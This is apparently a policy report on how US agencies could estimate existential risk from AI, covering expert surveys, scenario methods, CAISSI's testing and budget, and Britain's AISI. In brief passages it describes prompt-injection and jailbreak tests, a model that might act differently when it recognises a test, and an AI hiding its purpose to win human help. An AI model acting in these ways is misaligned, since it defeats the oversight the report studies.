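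AI Impacts, the research group behind that survey, ran another in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports a median of 10% from 1,489 answers to the question on extinction or lasting disempowerment. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, apparently citing the same survey, reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

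Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the later survey replied. Half of those who answered put the risk at 10% or more. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, only about a third of everyone contacted held that view. There is no proof that this happened, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings about its surveys have led people to underrate the method. But a low response rate can cause a large error that the sampling margin of error does not include.

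Who is surveyed can affect the estimate more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a discussion at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, in answer to a close variant of the researchers' question. The organisers note that the audience was self-selected, that their wording added a condition about "unimpeded" AI, and that more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

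Forecasting panels answer narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Its main question on catastrophe was about an AI-related event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute asked for separate answers under slow AI progress, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

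*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method with 272 experts in late 2025. Over three rounds, participants gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw what the others had written and could change their answers. This removes some disagreements caused by misunderstanding the question, and the anonymity reduces the influence of famous participants.

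| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 (SMARTmania) | Extinction or lasting, severe disempowerment | None reported | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| AI experts, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 2% |
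| AI experts, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Delphi panel, no new safeguards (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

None of these rows answers the question Congress asked in 2022. The researchers' surveys combine extinction with disempowerment, and the 2023 question sets no deadline, so nobody can convert its median into a risk over 30 years. The forecasting panel's threshold is about 800 million deaths, far short of extinction. The Delphi panel's definition includes a purely financial loss of $100 billion, which explains how environmental harm and unemployment could also pass the 10% mark.

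The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile even where their questions are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050. The experts put the chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031 at one in four, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by that date. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for catastrophic harm from "dangerous capabilities" alone by 2030, even though its threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi definition also counted intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy, which may account for part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

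The most serious problem with all these estimates is calibration. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them. No one can check an extinction forecast that way, and skill at predicting elections or prices may not carry over to predicting extinction. Technical expertise may not carry over either, because a machine-learning researcher knows a good deal about the first two steps of the event tree above but little about whether governments would react in time or whether anyone would survive.

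Forecasts also depend on unstated assumptions about policy. Some of the institute's panellists expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low estimates therefore depend partly on governments acting, so a legislator who cited them as a reason to do nothing would be reasoning in a circle. A commenter on Hanania's article points out the same error. High estimates may also be conditional. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, but only without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no date in the statement that Klainerman cites.

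An agency short of experts could ask AI models for an estimate, but agreement among the models would be no substitute for agreement among independent judges. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. However, 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

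### Combining the answers

Anyone who reports a panel's view has to combine many estimates into one, and when the estimates differ this widely, the choice of formula can determine the result. Suppose, in another invented example, that five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

- The median is the middle answer, 1%.
- The arithmetic mean is 61.11 ÷ 5, or about 12%.
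- The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product, is about 0.9%.

The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the most worried expert's answer. Without it, the mean falls from 12% to 2.8%. The geometric mean is sensitive to the lowest answer. If the least worried expert answered 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, it would fall from 0.9% to 0.35%, and an answer of zero would reduce it to zero. The median would stay at 1% with either of these lower answers, but it ignores how far apart the experts are.

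Each way of averaging the estimates assumes something about why the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one expert has the right model of the problem but nobody knows which, because a decision-maker then has to take the 50% estimate seriously. The geometric mean makes sense if everyone is estimating the same quantity and tends to be wrong by some multiple. Disagreement about AI looks more like the first case, since people who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect a superintelligence have different models of the problem. But the average then describes a view that none of them holds. An agency should publish the individual answers with the reasons behind them, and explain its formula if it also gives a summary figure.

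### Pricing imagined disasters

Insurers sometimes have to put a price on events that have never happened. The US Treasury's terrorism insurance program has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this practice to AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Their proposed procedure moves events from the last group into the second:

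1. An agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the resulting loss.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for real events.
4. The agency combines the figures into a revised estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story and repeats the process.

The combined estimate is the sum of each scenario's yearly rate multiplied by its loss. In an invented example, a scenario with a yearly probability of one in 1,000 and a loss of $500 billion adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who writes no scenarios and notices each danger with probability π. That analyst misses a share 1 − π of the expected loss. If π were 0.2, the analyst's estimate in this example would be $400 million a year too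 low.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because it measures the shortfall against the procedure's own estimate, which may be far from the truth. Carpenter and colleagues concede that there is no "reality check" on losses from imagined events. They treat the problem as random error that averages out to zero, but underwriters who had all read the same alarming or reassuring literature would share a bias that more rounds would not remove. They do consider how the process would handle underwriters who greatly overestimate a danger, and they stress that the storytellers and the underwriters should be independent of each other.

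The terrorism precedent also applies only in part. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but for AI the likelihood is harder to estimate than the losses. The chance of a bomb at exactly that corner on exactly that morning is close to zero, so the estimate is useful only if the scenario represents a whole class of attacks. Someone must then judge how large that class is, and vivid detail tends to make a scenario seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely.

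The published collection of scenarios would be useful despite these objections. Engineers, emergency planners and the companies could point out steps that would not work, or safeguards that would stop the chain of events. Their corrections would improve the event trees even if Congress ignored every price.

### Looking for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, was sceptical of forecasts, so in 2025 he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked instead whether AI could kill everyone at all. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

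The team could not fully defend the hypothesis. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, but that the team could not rule out extinction by the other two routes. Each route would be immensely difficult, and none could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI system could succeed only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the physical systems involved, won human help while hiding its purpose, and kept operating after society had collapsed.

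This study helps answer an objection to the whole debate from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. "AI will probably kill everyone" does not meet that standard because nobody can test it beforehand. A claim that extinction requires certain abilities is easier to examine because evaluators can test present models for at least some of them, such as deception or the ability to run for long periods without human help.

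The study identifies a possible route but does not estimate its probability. The team asked whether an AI system could succeed, leaving aside whether one would try. Failing to find a route would not have proved safety either, because the team examined dangers that people already understand, and those who fear superintelligence expect it to find methods that people have not considered. That argument is logically fair, but it could be used to defend any prediction against any evidence. An agency should give it little weight unless its proponents can name an observation that would change their minds.

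### Planning without probabilities

Some researchers conclude that governments should stop trying to rank these risks and prepare for many of them at once. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that certain AI harms are deep uncertainties and not risks in the usual sense. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) bases a planning procedure on a similar premise. Officials can prepare for a model copying itself to rented computers, without knowing how likely that is, by asking who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal power it would have to shut the machines down.

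The paper builds a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class, it varies three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. It then rates each capability a government might need in each scenario by whether it would apply, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether it has a substitute, how well it would work and what damage it might do to others.

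So far they have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and they treat the results as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. All but one of the 13 capabilities would need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, none of which had a substitute, so a government with most of these capabilities might still fail.

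Mengesha and colleagues support their case with Britain's preparations for a pandemic. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. This is good evidence against preparing for one narrow scenario but weaker evidence against estimating likelihoods, since the register correctly ranked a pandemic high.

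The main objection to planning without probabilities is that it still relies on them implicitly. A government cannot afford all 65 capabilities, and choosing among them by counting how many scenarios call for each one gives every scenario equal weight. The library has 28 scenarios, seven of them classed as existential, so a simple count implicitly treats a quarter of AI crises as threats to human survival, which is a strong assumption. In an older American planning effort, 12 of the 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues concede that leaving out weights is not neutral, because the library's composition then determines the weighting, and that adding weights brings back the problem of prediction.

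Setting thresholds also requires estimating probability. Mengesha and colleagues favour "if-then" commitments, under which a dangerous capability triggers a safety measure without anyone having to predict when it will appear. But someone must decide which capability is dangerous enough to justify the measure, and that involves judging how likely harm would be once a model has it.

A rough probability is often enough for such a decision. Suppose that a $10 billion program would cut the risk of human extinction by a tenth, and that the government values each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly the scale that American regulators use. The program is worthwhile if

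probability × 0.1 × 8 billion × $10 million > $10 billion

which is true for any probability above about one in 800,000. If the government counted only the 340 million or so people in the United States, the threshold would be about one in 34,000. An official who cannot choose between 0.1% and 10% does not need to, because both are far above either threshold. In that range, the planners are right that arguments over the exact figure waste time.

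The calculation is less helpful at the extremes. The event tree above allowed probabilities as low as one in a billion, which would fail both tests. And because the stakes are so large, the formula would justify almost any expense to avoid even a slim chance of catastrophe, which many people take as a sign that it is flawed. It also leaves out what society would lose by slowing AI down. Vermeer rejects a general halt because people care about AI's benefits, and he would not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Assigning a lead agency or rehearsing a shutdown costs little, and the case for doing so hardly depends on the estimate. A long pause in frontier development would mean far greater losses, and anyone who proposes or opposes one is relying on a view of the probability, whether or not they state it.

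## Do federal agencies have the people, the tests and the independence?

Even a rough estimate of the danger requires people who can test frontier models and check developers' claims about them. The federal government's main team for that work is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. CAISSI evaluates individual models and does not estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but an agency required to estimate that risk would probably have to rely on it.

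### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. The leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

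CAISSI's present name follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order gives both terms the same meaning for now and does not change any statute. CAISSI therefore works on the same kind of models as before, and its name doesn't mean it specialises in systems more capable than people.

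NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated the day after the order, lists the institute's work in the field as research, testing, guidelines, standards and help in applying them. All of this is useful for assessing risk, but an assessor must also judge who might misuse a model, how well society would cope and how fast the technology will change. A standards body has little experience with such questions.

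The centre also has very little money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or secure facilities.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. A new director started in April 2026 and was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director, and the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations.

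At times the administration has bypassed CAISI. A June 2026 executive order assigned the design of classified tests for hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and did not mention CAISI. According to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements but was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order. By October CAISI had a role in the administration's plans for testing models before release, so it may be less marginal than its omission from the June order suggests.

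### What the tests measure

Most of the centre's published work measures what a model can do and how easily someone can make it misbehave. In September 2025, it released a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 standardised tests. In one set of tests, evaluators hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

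These are useful measurements of how well a model resists abuse, but they are weak evidence of the centre's independence, because an administration competing with China had good reason to welcome them.

The centre uses outside help in its work on chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, developed a benchmark called DualChem with the centre under a joint research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The answers are "dual-use", meaning the same process could produce a beneficial material or a harmful one.

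Scale tested about 30 frontier models on 600 questions. They generally got about half right, and the best got about 67%. The margin of sampling error on a score of 67% is about four percentage points, so the best models' lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

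Scale's researchers were interested in how much a novice gains from using a model, which evaluators call uplift:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

A score on written questions does not measure either probability. Suppose a novice needs ten correct answers in a row from a model that is right 67% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.67¹⁰, or about 2%. A novice who can check each answer and ask again will do much better. One who lacks the manual skill to carry out the procedure may fail even with perfect instructions. To measure uplift, evaluators have to give the same task to people with and without the model, preferably in a laboratory, which costs far more than a written test.

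The government still has a good reason to own such tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so DualChem's developers kept its questions out of circulation. NIST has applied the same idea more widely. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

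Neither DualChem nor the DeepSeek comparison measures how often a model would do serious harm of its own accord. Researchers call this its propensity, and it matters more than chemistry for loss of control. Testing can put a limit on propensity only slowly. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / *n*

If a model doesn't misbehave in 10,000 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, a model that performed ten million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. This upper limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test.

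Evaluators also have to decide what counts as misbehaviour. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, but an evaluator who does not examine every step may miss a serious mistake.

Tests of this kind also don't cover two parts of the problem. One is internal deployment, in which a developer may use a model inside the company for months before an outside evaluator sees it. The other is the effect of AI on society. Whether people hand decisions over to machines depends on thousands of employers and officials, and nobody can observe that by testing a single model.

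### Closer to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to the version on CNA, a Singapore news site, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November, two former officials told AP that CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

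Critics fear political interference, in which officials alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such assessments to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The concern is stronger because the President considers AI doom a "hoax" and because the centre had to withdraw an announcement in June.

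The more favourable reading of the move is that the centre had too little influence where it was. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Others told AP that the move could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. Both would help an agency with $10 million a year and no permanent director. Kratsios and Cairncross also hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so congressional committees can question them about the centre's work.

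Both readings may be right, because the centre could gain influence over policy while losing control over its own findings. Working near the President's advisers could help its staff get a dangerous model delayed, but it could also make it harder for them to tell Congress that the President is wrong. If Congress intends to use the assessment as a check on the executive branch, the loss of independence would matter more than the gain in influence. AP reports no case in which the White House changed a test result, so the concern is about what the arrangement permits. An informal arrangement is especially hard to judge because no public rule states who may edit or withhold a finding.

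### The Super Intelligence Force and its risk report

President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. None of the four made a career in AI research, so the task force depends on others for technical judgement.

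According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force has 120 days to report to the President and the White House chief of staff. Its report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The deadline falls in mid-February 2027, counting from the task force's first official meeting on 15 October.

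At that meeting, the task force agreed to commission a separate risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- model control and accountability.

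The first two cover much of the danger from misuse. "Model control" could cover loss of control if the advisers interpret it broadly enough to examine whether people could stop a much more capable system. But they could also satisfy the request by recommending better audits of existing products. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious place on the list, although it could fall under the "other concerns" mentioned in the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

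PCAST's previous report on AI, which the council considered in April 2024 under President Biden, was about using AI to speed up scientific research (PCAST, 2025). The new report may therefore be the council's first attempt at a broad assessment of AI's dangers. Its independence is also open to question, because David Sacks, a technology investor and the President's former AI adviser, is an external participant in the task force. AP reports that he also serves on the President's technology advisory council, apparently PCAST itself. If so, he has a part in both commissioning and writing the report.

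Neither report appears to have been public by early December 2026. On 3 December, the task force met companies that had signed the September accord, and they set dates for hiring auditors and introducing internal controls. The White House statement, as given in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), included one judgement about risk, repeating "the government's assessment" that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials can evidently reach a view on an AI danger quickly when they need one, but an outsider would need the evidence and reasoning behind this assessment to know how much weight to give it.

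The task force has a conflict of interest because it has to keep the United States ahead in AI and also judge whether the technology is safe. Congress once created a similar conflict by having the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics argued that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

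In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said that officials would not simply wait for developers to declare their own safety work finished. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. Verification would need technical staff, and the government's best-known team for this work has $10 million a year.

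### Other possible authors

Congress could give the assessment to a different body. The main candidates have different strengths.

| Body | Relevant expertise | Access to companies' evidence | Independence from the White House |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Testing frontier models | Voluntary agreements | Weak, and probably declining |
| NSA | Hacking and computer security | Voluntary, under the June 2026 order | Weak |
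| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear and biological science, computing | Voluntary partnerships | Moderate |
| DHS and FEMA | Emergencies and infrastructure | None under the 2022 Act | Weak |
| Director of National Intelligence | Foreign threats | Limited for American companies | Weak while the director leads the task force |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Auditing and technology assessment | Strong for agencies, weak for companies | Strong |
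| National Academies | Outside scientists in most fields | Voluntary | Strong, but dependent on sponsors |
| Federally funded research centres | Varies; some have AI specialists | Can handle confidential data that sponsors obtain | Moderate |

The NSA probably has the best staff for judging whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack, because it can compare the model's methods with techniques that governments keep secret. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the administration planned a partnership in which AI companies and national security agencies would share intelligence on threats and jointly test models for weaknesses by attacking them. But cyberattacks are only one part of the existential risk from AI, and probably not the most likely direct route to extinction.

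The Energy Department's laboratories have a similar advantage for nuclear weapons. An ordinary evaluator cannot tell whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct, because the correct answer is secret. The department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for this kind of knowledge since 2024. Some laboratories also study pathogens and run supercomputers, which may be why S. 2938 would make the Secretary of Energy responsible for evaluating existential risk from AI.

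The laboratories also offer a precedent for independence. Each year, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories report their own judgement of whether the stockpile is safe and reliable. By law, the Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass these reports to the President unchanged, and the President must forward them to Congress. A similar rule for AI would let a Secretary disagree with the scientists in a covering letter but not rewrite their findings. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratories know far more about weapons they designed than about models that belong to private companies.

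The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA already have a legal duty to assess global catastrophic risk. Their decision to hire RAND suggests that they lacked the analysts to assess all six threats. FEMA's knowledge would be most valuable at the last step of the event tree, where analysts ask how many people would survive a disaster and whether they could recover.

The Director of National Intelligence sends Congress a threat assessment every year, so the office's staff know how to state their confidence in a judgment and put secrets in a separate annex. They are well placed to judge what Chinese developers are doing, but less so to study the American companies at the frontier, because federal rules restrict what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, including American companies. Clayton's two roles are another difficulty, because as head of the task force he is responsible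 for American leadership in AI, and as director he would have to report if that effort were becoming a threat.

GAO is the most independent candidate. It works for Congress, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. It has had a team for science and technology assessment since 2019. Federal law gives it broad rights to agencies' records, so it could examine how CAISI reached a conclusion and whether the White House changed it. But it has no general right to a private company's test results, and its auditors do not run large evaluations of frontier models.

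The National Academies, private institutions chartered to advise the government, could assemble better scientists than any agency employs. But their committees often take more than a year to report, and developers may have released several generations of models by then. Federally funded research centres, such as the one RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security, can work faster and have experience with confidential data. However, the sponsoring agency writes the question they answer, which may be why the 2024 assessment had no cumulative estimate.

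No single agency combines technical skill, access to companies and independence. Dividing the work would probably be better. CAISI and the national laboratories could test models, the intelligence agencies could cover foreign developers, and a panel outside the executive branch could combine the results and sign the assessment. GAO could then audit the process. This would cost more and take longer than a report from one agency, and the panel would still see only what the companies agreed to show the testers.

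### Expertise inside Congress

Congress used to employ its own technical analysts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members did not want to depend on the executive branch for advice on complex technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its staff wrote about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

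OTA was willing to question a President's favourite project. In 1984, it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, on President Reagan's plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. Supporters of the plan attacked the paper, but Reagan had no power to dismiss OTA's staff.

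Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, starting with Congress itself, and in 1995 they ended funding for its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Critics said OTA's studies arrived too late for votes and duplicated other work, and some considered it biased towards Democrats. The office then had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million, more than twice CAISI's allocation even before adjusting for inflation. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it again. GAO's technology team now does some of the same work.

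A revived OTA would need time to hire staff and regain members' trust. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) instead recommends a committee with members from both chambers. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, is mainly concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. It considers the potential threat to the world significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

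A joint select committee is a temporary body with members from the House and the Senate. It could bring together work now split among committees on commerce, intelligence, the armed services, homeland security and science. Congress could also give it the power to issue subpoenas, which none of the scientific bodies in the table has over companies. Companies could still use the courts to delay compliance, but the committee would start with more leverage than an agency that relies on voluntary cooperation.

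The two chambers could create such a committee by concurrent resolution, which the President cannot veto. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, so they would still need some Republican support.

Joint select committees of Congress have a mixed record. In 2011, Congress created one with six Democrats and six Republicans to reduce the budget deficit and promised a quick vote on its proposals, but the members could not agree on any. An AI committee could also deadlock, because members disagree about both the danger and the remedy. It would also need to borrow or hire technical staff to interpret the test results it subpoenaed. A committee is therefore better suited to obtaining evidence and questioning witnesses than to writing the assessment.

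### Is the shortage of expertise permanent?

Some people doubt that the government will ever have enough AI specialists, whichever body Congress chooses. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times as much. Hiring is often slow, and specialists may have to sell shares or give up other income to avoid conflicts of interest. If these rules cannot change, the companies will always understand their models better than the officials who assess them do.

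Paul Christiano's career is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots using people's ratings. He was head of safety at the centre from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He now puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. So the government recruited a leading specialist who took extreme risks seriously, and he stayed for more than a year after the change of administration. But one case does not show that the government could recruit fifty such people, and he no longer works there full-time.

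Agencies also have ways around the ordinary hiring rules. Under a 1970 law, universities and nonprofit organisations can lend staff to the government for up to two years, extendable to four. Since the late 1990s, Congress has let the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hire scientists and engineers outside normal civil service procedures. In December 2025, Kupor's office launched the US Tech Force to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two-year terms. Kupor helps lead the task force and is in charge of federal hiring policy, so he could press for similar arrangements for AI evaluators.

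Outside contractors can supply skills even faster. DualChem shows that a small agency can get a specialised test without employing everyone who writes the questions. Fenkell says Scale could do the same in any field the government chose, while officials would still analyse the results and make policy.

Relying on outside advisers and contractors can create conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation while advising an agency that evaluates AI models. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Neither tie proves that anyone's judgement is biased, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who know most. But the government needs enough permanent staff to recognise when a contractor has asked the wrong question or an adviser has an interest in the answer.

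Pay rules did not cause the centre's other problems: a director was dismissed within days, the June order did not mention the centre, and its budget is $10 million. Matching the British budget would cost about $70 million more each year, a small sum for the federal government. Congress could provide that money, create special pay rates and give the director a fixed term. A specialist deciding whether to accept a lower salary would probably care about all three, and about whether the White House could suppress the results.

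## What have other governments managed to assess?

Britain spends about eight times as much as the United States on testing frontier models, so its results are a fair guide to what a better-funded public body can learn. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023. The European Union legally requires AI companies to carry out assessments, and China has added AI to its emergency planning. An international panel of scientists reviews the published research.

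### Britain's testing institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in October 2023. Government papers published at the same time concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out a threat to humanity from AI. Sunak told people not to lose sleep over it, according to The Courier's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*. In February 2025, a new government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". It told staff to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

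Britain's AISI received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The budget described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. It also set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Britain built that team in about three years, which weakens the claim that governments can never hire enough specialists.

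Despite its funding, AISI still has limited access to the models it tests. Developers let it send requests to models that run on their own servers, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, its staff often cannot train a model further, as a determined attacker might, so they may underestimate what the model can do. AISI also has no power to approve or ban a model, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains.

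A company can refuse to give AISI access to a model. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. The reply, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, did not confirm or deny the report about Anthropic.

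### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's early cyber tests measured one skill at a time. To test whether a model could carry out a whole attack, AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the entire network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

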